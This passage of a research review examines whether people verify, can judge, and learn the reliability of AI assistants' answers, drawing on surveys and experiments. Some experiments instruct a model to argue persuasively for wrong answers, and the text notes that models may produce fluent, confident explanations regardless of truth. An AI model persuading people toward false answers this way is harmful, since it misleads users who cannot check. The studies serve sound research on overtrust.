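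The students also described their habits in interviews, and nobody observed them studying. Much of what the paper calls reliance means turning to a source for help. A student who asks a chatbot and then checks the answer is using it without fully relying on it, which may be sensible if they doubt it.

### Do people check the answers?

Reliance includes acting on an answer without checking it, so how often people check is relevant here. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 regular AI users, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. We can't convert "some of the time" into a rate, just as we can't with "sometimes" in the answers about errors. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the AI gave. About 39% gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason to double-check.

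Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, with 56% saying so in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* concludes that almost nobody clicks through, based on a figure of 4% from the same Reuters Institute survey. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. About 10% do so each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%, so the two figures are consistent.

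Both are self-reports, and browsing records show people clicking much less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
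|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, a third of people said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers to the sources. If that third clicked only half the time, and nobody else clicked, the overall rate would be about 17%, but the browsing records show 1%. The two studies covered different countries, and people who search a lot count for more in browsing records than in a survey. Chapekis and colleagues also counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, and they collected the Overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. These differences could explain part of the gap, but people probably also overstate how often they click.

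Low click rates don't prove that people believe the answers, because someone may ignore the AI Overview or not care enough about the question to check. People also click for reasons other than doubt. According to The Decoder, 51% of chatbot users who click through want more detail and 44% want to verify something.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, and on fewer from the other assistants. They still gave most of the assistants average satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the task gave these students a reason to check the sources.

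People can also question the assistant itself. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 logged exchanges with chatbots. When users replied to an answer that could be checked, they asked for support (e.g. "Are you sure?") or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. The rate varied widely between conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers.

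These logs leave out people who stopped after reading an answer, and they don't record clicks or searches elsewhere. Someone who looked up the answer on another website and then carried on chatting would count as accepting it. Only 1.3% of the answers in the released records included a web address, so users often had no link to follow. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is a weak check, because the reply comes from the same system that gave the answer.

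People's ratings of their own skill are not a good substitute for observing what they do either. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared how much people thought they knew about AI with how they did on a test. The correlation was about 0.06, though all three studies came from one research programme.

### Why use is a poor measure of trust

People may use an assistant they doubt because it is quick, free, or built into something they already use. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 54% of people had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week. Search engines show these answers whether or not users ask for them, so seeing one doesn't mean a person trusts AI.

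The harm a mistake would do matters too. Suppose asking an assistant takes 1 minute, and looking up the answer takes 10 minutes but is always reliable. Jonas wants a substitute for an ingredient, and Kira has a question about her taxes.

| | Jonas | Kira |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the assistant to be right | 70% | 95% |
| Time lost if it is wrong | 10 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Expected cost of relying on it | 1 + 0.30 × 10 = 4 minutes | 1 + 0.05 × 300 = 16 minutes |
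| Cost of looking it up | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Best choice | Rely on the assistant | Look it up |

Jonas relies on the assistant and Kira doesn't, although Kira trusts it much more. A researcher who inferred trust from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that Jonas trusts it more. If Jonas had Kira's tax question, his expected loss from relying on the assistant would be 91 minutes, and he would look up the answer too.

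### Which inferences are safe?

If two people face the same question, with the same stakes and alternatives, and are equally sure of their own answers, the one who follows the assistant more readily probably trusts it more. Experiments can come close to these conditions by assigning tasks at random and recording people's first answers. Differences between groups in how much they follow the assistant, measured by the weight of advice and the reliance ratios, are then reasonable evidence of differences in trust. Usage figures from everyday life don't meet these conditions.

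Behaviour is also more informative when it costs money, as in O'Neill's example of buying bottled water. Paying for professional advice after getting a free answer from an assistant is better evidence of doubt than telling a pollster that AI is unreliable. Even then, the person may be paying because the stakes are high rather than because they distrust the assistant.

Inferring reliance from stated trust is safest when comparing groups that do the same task with the same tool, because the more trusting group will probably follow more advice on average. A poll in which 70% of people say they trust an assistant does not show that 70% follow its advice, or that the other 30% ignore it. A fall in trust also may not reduce use if assistants remain quick and free.

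Pollsters who want to measure reliance should therefore ask about it directly. They could ask respondents what they did with the last answer they received, whether they checked it, and what they would have done without it. With respondents' permission, researchers could compare some of these reports with browsing records to estimate how much people overstate their checking.

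## Can people tell an assistant's correct answers from its wrong ones?

People would have less need to check an assistant's answers if they could spot the wrong ones by reading them. To test this, researchers show people individual answers, ask whether each is correct, and compare their judgements with the truth. People mostly do only a little better than chance on questions they can't answer themselves.

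### Two gaps between models and readers

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that answers from three AI models were correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test with questions of high-school to professional difficulty. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. Each model also explained its answers. Few participants had expert knowledge of the subjects, so most had to judge mainly from the explanations.

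The researchers also extracted each model's own confidence, which assistants don't normally display. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen letter relative to the other three. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
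|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's. An AUC of 0.59 is only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error came mostly from overestimating the models. With GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was only about 0.02, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three models. Measuring only calibration would have made these participants look nearly as good as the model, although they could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

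People who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at judging answers about it. For GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for everyone else. After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants gave their own. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

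### Length and expressions of doubt

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Some were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some only stated the answer and how sure the model was. People gave higher ratings to answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

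The explanations also began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People gave much higher ratings when the phrase expressed more confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. With GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when its confidence was 65% or lower and "sure" when it was above 75%. In this subset, people's calibration error fell to between 0.11 and 0.23, and their AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

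This is a simulation, because no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.65 and the calibration error averaged 0.20 across all the cut-offs they tried. Both are better than with the default explanations, but the improvement is smaller than with the best cut-offs.

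Recognising doubtful answers did not help participants answer the questions correctly, because they didn't know what to put instead. This ability would probably be more useful outside the laboratory, where people can look up an answer they doubt or ring a pharmacist.

Such wording can help only as much as the model's own confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* collects published results for factual questions, in which the AUC of models' confidence is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. A reader with no knowledge of the subject who followed the wording perfectly would do no better than that. Even at 0.85, cutting a 25% error rate to 5% would mean rejecting about 28% of the correct answers. The wording also gives readers no way to choose between answers if the model hedges them all equally.

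A developer can instead have an assistant withhold doubtful answers, but this may affect how people treat the answers it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people sound AI advice on either all or only some of their personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, while the others tended to accept less. The researchers chose at random which advice to withhold, so the quality of the advice given was the same in both groups and can't explain the difference.

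### Finer displays of uncertainty

The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are now old, and more recent experiments have tried richer displays of uncertainty and newer kinds of explanation. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Three other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on words with high uncertainty.

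Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and followed fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead of checking. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate.

The word shading may have misled people because it shows how predictable each word was, not whether the claim is true. Most words in a false sentence are ordinary, so a false answer could be mostly unshaded and look safe. But Villavicencio and colleagues also calculated the scores differently for each display, so we can't be sure the level of detail caused the differences.

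### Does it help to see the reasoning?

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and assistants often show users a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people judge the answers. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who had studied the subjects but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

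| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning behind an answer accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. Their judgements were correct 60.4% of the time, the same rate as for people who saw arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement, but these figures don't support such a sharp contrast.

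People who saw the two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which matters more if a mistake would have serious consequences. But each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54% and 47% could easily be due to chance.

Participants accepted more answers but judged them less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

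Knowing the material helped a lot. Among participants who saw only the answer, those who said they immediately knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% of those who said they couldn't solve the problem. Steyvers and colleagues found that self-rated knowledge made little difference, which seems to conflict with this result. But they asked about whole subjects, and a person who is good at physics may still not know the answer to a particular problem.

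### Errors in the reasoning itself

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI explanations to see which kinds people notice. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, along with an AI response that judged whether the behaviour was acceptable and explained why. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail.

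| Explanation | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, which they could find by comparing sentences with each other or with the picture. They noticed far fewer omissions, which were also the most common fault in the model reasoning that researchers examined without planting errors in it. A reader can find an omission only by knowing what should have been there. For example, if an assistant answering a question about a headache never mentions that a sudden onset would be an emergency, the person asking will notice only if they already know that.

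Park and colleagues also randomly varied the tone of the explanation. When it used words such as "definitely" and "clear", the odds that people reported an error were about 40% lower than with neutral wording. For example, if 50% of readers would report an error in the neutral version, about 38% would report it in the confident one. The confident tone had no measurable effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, so a survey of trust would have missed the drop in reported errors.

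People who agreed with the verdict trusted the AI much more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge reasoning by whether they like the conclusion. That is plausible, but careful readers would also produce some of this pattern, because people who find an error should trust the AI less, and participants answered the question about errors first.

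### Medical answers that read well

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in *NEJM AI*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied how lay people judge medical answers. They took real patients' questions and doctors' replies from a telemedicine website and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors rated the AI's answers for accuracy. About 100 members of the public then judged a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

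People considered 95% of the AI's high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of its low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the two AI percentages corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54 for distinguishing high-accuracy answers from low-accuracy ones. People also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' replies, some of which were hurried and full of typing errors. In a separate experiment, people who tried to say whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were correct about half the time.

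The results are weaker evidence of overtrust than the paper's title suggests, because an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" without any doctor calling it inaccurate. Each doctor answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate, and three "maybes" and a "yes" counted as low accuracy. A lay person who called such an answer valid was not clearly mistaken.

The doctors who set this standard also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other doctors rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing who wrote them, Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers labeled "low accuracy" may therefore have been more accurate than the label suggests.

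### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to an AI changes how willing people are to do so. In these experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in text online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got the questions wrong.

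In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI, which matters for search engines that put an AI summary above the results.

One experiment also recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, people were right 28% of the time and their average confidence was 30, which closely matches their accuracy if we read the scale as a percentage. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and their average confidence was 76. Because accuracy fell, some people must have given wrong answers when they would have been right without AI.

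Money made people somewhat more careful. When they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, people in this experiment consulted the AI for an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. They still almost never declined to answer. In two later experiments, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, and those with AI then declined 7% or 8% of the time.

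Participants had no way of knowing that the advice was wrong, and someone whose assistant has usually been right about films has a good reason to accept its answer about a uniform. This weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that, because the advice was wrong, accepting it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The experiment is better evidence that these wrong answers were hard to spot than that people were foolish to believe them. Three newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered the questions correctly, apart from one about an Italian comedy. Users of those models might benefit from saying "I don't know" less often. Nobody has yet tested whether the drop in "I don't know" answers is as large when the AI is usually right.

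### When is a cue worth using?

In these experiments people often judged answers by length, clarity, tone, or whether they agreed with the conclusion. These cues help only if they differ between an assistant's right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. If it sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a confident answer has an 82% chance of being right, so tone is almost useless as a cue. Tone becomes useful if the assistant sounds confident in only 30% of its wrong answers, because a confident answer then has a 92% chance of being right and an unconfident one has a 36% chance.

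Judging people's answers by their fluency and detail is probably reasonable, because someone who knows nothing about kidney disease will usually struggle to write a clear page about it. But a language model can write a clear page whether or not its claims are true. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may make this worse. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Once a model has generated an answer, it may also produce whatever explanation best fits that answer, right or wrong.

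Contradictions and details that the reader can check against something else are better cues. Expressions of doubt can be too, if the developer has tied them to the model's confidence. But users usually can't tell whether the developer has done this, and the cue may become more or less useful when the developer replaces the model.

### Tests full of wrong answers

The main weakness of these experiments is that their assistants are wrong much more often than most assistants are in ordinary use. Half the answers were wrong in the studies by Palod et al. and Villavicencio et al., and nearly all were wrong in the film experiments. Researchers include this many wrong answers to get enough errors to study, as von Felten et al. did with their disease-screening models, but a high share of wrong answers can make people look far too trusting.

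For example, people who saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning accepted 75% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones. The table shows what would happen for every 100 answers if people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates on tests where the model made fewer errors.

| Wrong answers in the test | Answers judged correct | Answers actually correct | Gap | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
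|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.5 | 50 | +14.5 | 27 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 70.8 | 80 | −9.2 | 10.8 | 20 |
| 10 | 72.9 | 90 | −17.1 | 5.4 | 22.5 |

People overtrust the model by 14.5 points when 50 of its 100 answers are wrong, but the same people undertrust it by 17.1 points when only 10 are wrong. In the second case, they would judge about 72 answers correctly, and most of their mistakes would be rejections of right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 correctly. People switch from overtrusting the model to undertrusting it when the share of wrong answers falls below about 32%.

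Palod and colleagues' main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It would fall from 42% in the first row to 7% in the last, even though people had become no better at judging answers. The AUC would be about 0.60 in every row because it compares how people treat right and wrong answers and doesn't depend on how many of each there are.

The study by Steyvers and colleagues shows how much selection can matter in practice. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those the researchers selected to cover the full range of its confidence. That 22-point drop is larger than participants' whole calibration error of 17 points. PaLM 2, however, scored 51% on the full test and 50% on the selected questions, so selection hardly explains why people overestimated it. (The full test is itself probably harder than most questions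 people ask assistants.)

Selection also affects discrimination if it changes the kind of error people see. A wrong answer about a turtle's colour in a little-known film may be harder to spot than a typical error about train times or tax rules. When almost all the advice is wrong, as in the film experiments, researchers can't measure discrimination because there are too few right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

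Researchers can avoid part of the problem by publishing acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. Anyone with a good estimate of an assistant's accuracy on everyday questions could then recalculate the gap, as in the table. This assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates if errors were rarer, but they might accept more of both kinds. The best check would be to have people judge a random sample of answers from real conversations, with enough participants to include many errors even if each person saw only one or two.

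## Does trust move towards actual reliability with experience?

People who can't judge whether a particular answer is right might still learn over time how often an assistant is right, as Emil did by checking its answers against a reference book. Their trust would then be warranted as well as calibrated, because it would change if the assistant got better or worse. In experiments, people learn an assistant's accuracy fairly well when someone shows them the correct answers, and hardly at all otherwise.

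### Learning from a rigged assistant

Jones and colleagues tested this by fixing in advance how often an assistant was right. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size. The researchers wanted hard questions, and students in a trial run got 47% right, about the same as guessing.

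Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. For each participant, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

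Three of the four experiments used psychology students at one US university. In two of these, the fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about. In the other, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the researchers randomly chose which students would see the right answers after each conversation.

| Students | Fifth question | Saw the right answers | Accurate assistant | Half-accurate assistant | Inaccurate assistant |
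|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | Unsure | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| 128 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 97 | Confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Students who saw the right answers relied more on an assistant with a good record. Among students who didn't see them, the assistant's record made no measurable difference to how much they relied on it, even when it had been wrong all four times. The 10-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Because there were only 97 students, the accurate assistant could also have had a real advantage of about 10 points, but an advantage as large as the 46 points in the row above is very unlikely.

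The 67% is the share who switched from a right answer to a wrong one, since everyone in the last two rows started with the right answer to the fifth question and the assistant argued for the wrong one. The students who had learned to trust the assistant made this mistake most often. Their trust was reasonable, because they had just seen that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and all four of the assistant's were right. People with calibrated trust in a reliable assistant are still led astray when it is wrong.

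Other students in the same experiment got a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is: A", instead of a conversation. When they saw the right answers, 25% followed the final hint if earlier hints had been right, and 6% if earlier hints had been wrong. A good record had about as strong an effect for hints as for conversations on the researchers' main measure. People may therefore learn that a source tends to be right without building personal trust in it.

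In the second experiment in the table, students who never saw the right answers still resisted some of the false claims. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, the accurate version persuaded them 83% of the time and the inaccurate one 53%. They also said afterwards that the inaccurate version had made more false statements. But they followed both versions equally often on the fifth question, so they hadn't concluded that the inaccurate one was unreliable. A survey of these students would have detected a little learning that their behaviour on the fifth question didn't show.

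### Trust that starts high

The remaining experiment recruited US adults online and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. All participants who received advice saw the right answers. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any record, it persuaded them 83% of the time. After four right answers the figure was 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. After a mixed record it was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in assistants starts high and falls with evidence of error.

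That conclusion is a little too strong because the comparison was uneven. Most of the first conversations involved a true claim, while half of the last ones involved a false claim. In a fairer comparison that the researchers added later, a good record raised the figure from 74% to 90%, though this result was weaker in another version of the analysis.

Even a sensible person who starts with a high opinion of AI assistants would lose trust faster than they gained it. Suppose Lena has seen assistants give 20 answers, 17 of them right, so she expects 85% of future answers to be right. If the next four are right, her expectation rises 2.5 points, to 87.5% (21 out of 24). If all four are wrong, it falls 14 points, to 71% (17 out of 24).

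The students who followed the inaccurate assistant 61% of the time, after seeing it get every question wrong, were probably trusting it too much. By Lena's arithmetic, people could also have reason to keep some trust in an assistant after four errors. But an assistant that is right 85% of the time would make four errors in a row only about once in 2,000 tries, so someone who saw this should suspect that the new assistant is not like the old ones.

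Across all five conversations in this experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers.

The human advisers were other participants, who knew no more about the questions and often had to argue for an answer they thought was wrong, so the result doesn't show that people prefer AI advice to expert advice. The humans' messages were typically a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was human, and those who had a human guessed correctly only about half the time. The difference therefore probably comes from the AI's better arguments rather than from a belief that AI knows more than people.

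### What the experiments leave out

In everyday life, people can learn something about an assistant by asking about things they already know. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this source of information. Suppose a user is right with probability u on two-option questions, the assistant is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

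| User is right | Agreement with a 90% accurate assistant | Agreement with a 60% accurate assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 66% | 54% |
| 90% of the time | 82% | 58% |

A user who is guessing agrees with both assistants equally often, so they learn nothing about either. The participants were in this position because the researchers chose the first four questions so that each person had answered exactly two correctly. A nurse asking about common medicines is in the bottom row and could tell a good assistant from a poor one fairly quickly. But what she learns may not apply to employment law, where she needs the help more.

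The assistant's errors were also unusual because it was instructed to argue for falsehoods. Real assistants mostly make mistakes without such instructions, and we don't know whether those mistakes are easier or harder to resist. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to think hard. All five conversations took place in one session and were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment.

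In one respect, though, the experiments made learning easier than it is in real life, because they used assistants that were always right or always wrong, and popular products differ far less than that. Four right answers in a row are weak evidence that someone has the better assistant, since an assistant that is right 95% of the time has an 81% chance of giving them and one that is right 85% of the time has a 52% chance.

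People's estimates of an assistant's reliability improve slowly as they check more answers. If someone checks 25 answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error on their estimate is about 16 percentage points. With 100 answers, it is about 8. A person who checks two answers a week would need almost a year to reach 100, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

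### Which everyday tasks supply feedback?

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life may come late, have several possible causes, or never come. The table shows how this applies to some common requests.

| Request | What the user finds out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Within seconds, whether it runs | Security flaws, and errors on unusual inputs |
| Directions | The same day, whether the route works | Whether another route was faster |
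| A job application | Weeks later, whether they got an interview | Whether the letter made the difference |
| Diet or investment advice | After months or years, how things turned out | What would have happened otherwise |
| What to do about a headache | Within days, whether it got better | Whether the advice was safe |
| History, or a quarrel with a friend | Often nothing | Whether the answer was right |

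When users ask about a headache, experience can be worse than no feedback. Suppose that 1 headache in 100 has a dangerous cause, and an assistant tells everyone to lie down in a dark room. The headache passes for 99 users out of 100, which seems to them a good reason to trust the assistant more. Those 99 users would have had the same experience with an assistant that caught every emergency.

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, which writes code, to add a feature to a large existing program. After a lecture with demonstrations and a short exercise, 49% reported more trust in Copilot and 17% reported less. After ten days of work on the project, 39% reported a further increase and 37% reported a decrease.

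The students' reasons suggest that they were reacting to Copilot's results. Of the students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Many of those who reported no change said that Copilot had performed as they expected. But the study didn't measure how accurate Copilot was for each student, so we can't tell whether the students' trust became more accurate or only more varied.

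Programmers can also be wrongly reassured by code that works. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, cited by Shah and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more confident that their code was secure. Programmers see at once when a program crashes, but they may not discover a security flaw until someone exploits it. Their trust could therefore be well calibrated about whether code runs but not about whether it is secure.

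Relationship advice can't be checked against a set of correct answers. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. They rated it as more competent each day, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and became more willing to take its advice. This happened whether or not the chatbot had any personal information about them.

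The study does not show that the advice improved. Ratings of the chatbot's competence may have risen because people became better at asking for help or grew used to it. The analysis also covered only people who finished all five days, and about a tenth of those who started had dropped out, perhaps including some who were losing patience with the chatbot. Still, the ratings rose without any external check on the advice, while students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues who never saw the right answers showed no general rise in reliance. The two results are not directly comparable, because rating an adviser as competent is different from giving up one's own answer, and the study lasted five days rather than one session.

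### Rating the experience instead of the product

What people hear about an assistant before they use it can affect their opinion of it afterwards. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 162 US participants to one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each person first saw a page describing a model, but for two thirds of them the page described a different model from the one they were given. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was the far more capable GPT-5, or the other way round. Participants then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write to someone about a job and invent funny acronyms.

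Before they started, people rated their model's intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 on average if the page had oversold it, and 4.8 if the page had undersold it. The gap narrowed with use but did not fully close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually had, and the description had no measurable effect.

The researchers then examined what predicted the change in each person's impressions of the model, using one questionnaire about its usefulness and ease of use and another about its intelligence. For example, people who scored one standard deviation higher on whether the model met their expectations improved their rating of its usefulness by 0.47 standard deviations more.

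| Predictor | Change in perceived usefulness | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality differs clearly from zero. The top row is hard to reconcile with Morabito and colleagues' claim that both groups updated towards reality. Suppose Mats reads that a weak model is excellent, and Nora reads that an excellent model is weak. If the effect of the description simply wears off and both end up thinking their model is average, Mats's rating will fall and Nora's will rise, so both will seem to be learning even though neither has found out how good their model is.

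A noisy measure of quality may also have hidden some real learning. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as weakly with each other. Such noise makes any relationship look weaker. But the scores still showed that better models produced better work, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

If ratings mostly measure experience relative to expectations, they can rank products in the wrong order. Suppose people expect one assistant to handle 90% of their requests well and it handles 80%, while they expect another to handle 50% and it handles 65%. The second assistant could get better reviews because it exceeded expectations, even though it is less reliable. App ratings, satisfaction surveys and polls about which brand is most accurate could all have this problem.

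The case against public leaderboards is less direct. Morabito and colleagues argue that data from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, partly measures expectations. But users of the site choose between two answers without seeing the models' names until they have voted, which should remove much of the effect of reputation. In the experiment, by contrast, each person rated one model whose name they thought they knew. Users of the site may sometimes recognise a model from its style, but the experiment doesn't show how much this affects their votes. Another weakness of the votes is that people often can't tell which of two answers is correct.

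### Does it help to explain an AI's limitations?

If people learn slowly from use, a developer could instead tell them in advance where a system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK. The system was an image-analysis program rather than a chat assistant, and it estimated whether a photographed mole was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants judged 15 of its predictions, each shown with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it.

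One group got a basic introduction. Other groups also saw example predictions that were confident, unconfident or a mix of both. Another group saw the mix and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of a mole could greatly change the program's result.

The group that learned about this weakness rated individual predictions about 6 points higher out of 100 than the group with the basic introduction, both for trust and for estimated accuracy. Disclosing the weakness may have raised trust because people took it as a sign of openness or felt they understood the program better. Whether it also improved calibration depends on how the program's performance is measured. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six performance measures, and the two groups differed significantly on three of them for trust and four for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about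 trust in the system showed no reliable effect.

Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. This fits the results of the experiments with students, because participants never learned the true diagnoses and so had little to learn from except the program's own scores and pictures.

The researchers also found that the particular set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 30% of the variation in calibration, far more than the introduction did. They take this as a sign that people noticed how well the program was doing, but much of the effect may have appeared even if nobody had noticed. If everyone gave every set a rating of 70, a person whose set was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated, and one whose set was 90% accurate would be off by 20 points. The ratings themselves are better evidence of how much people noticed, and the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation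 in them.

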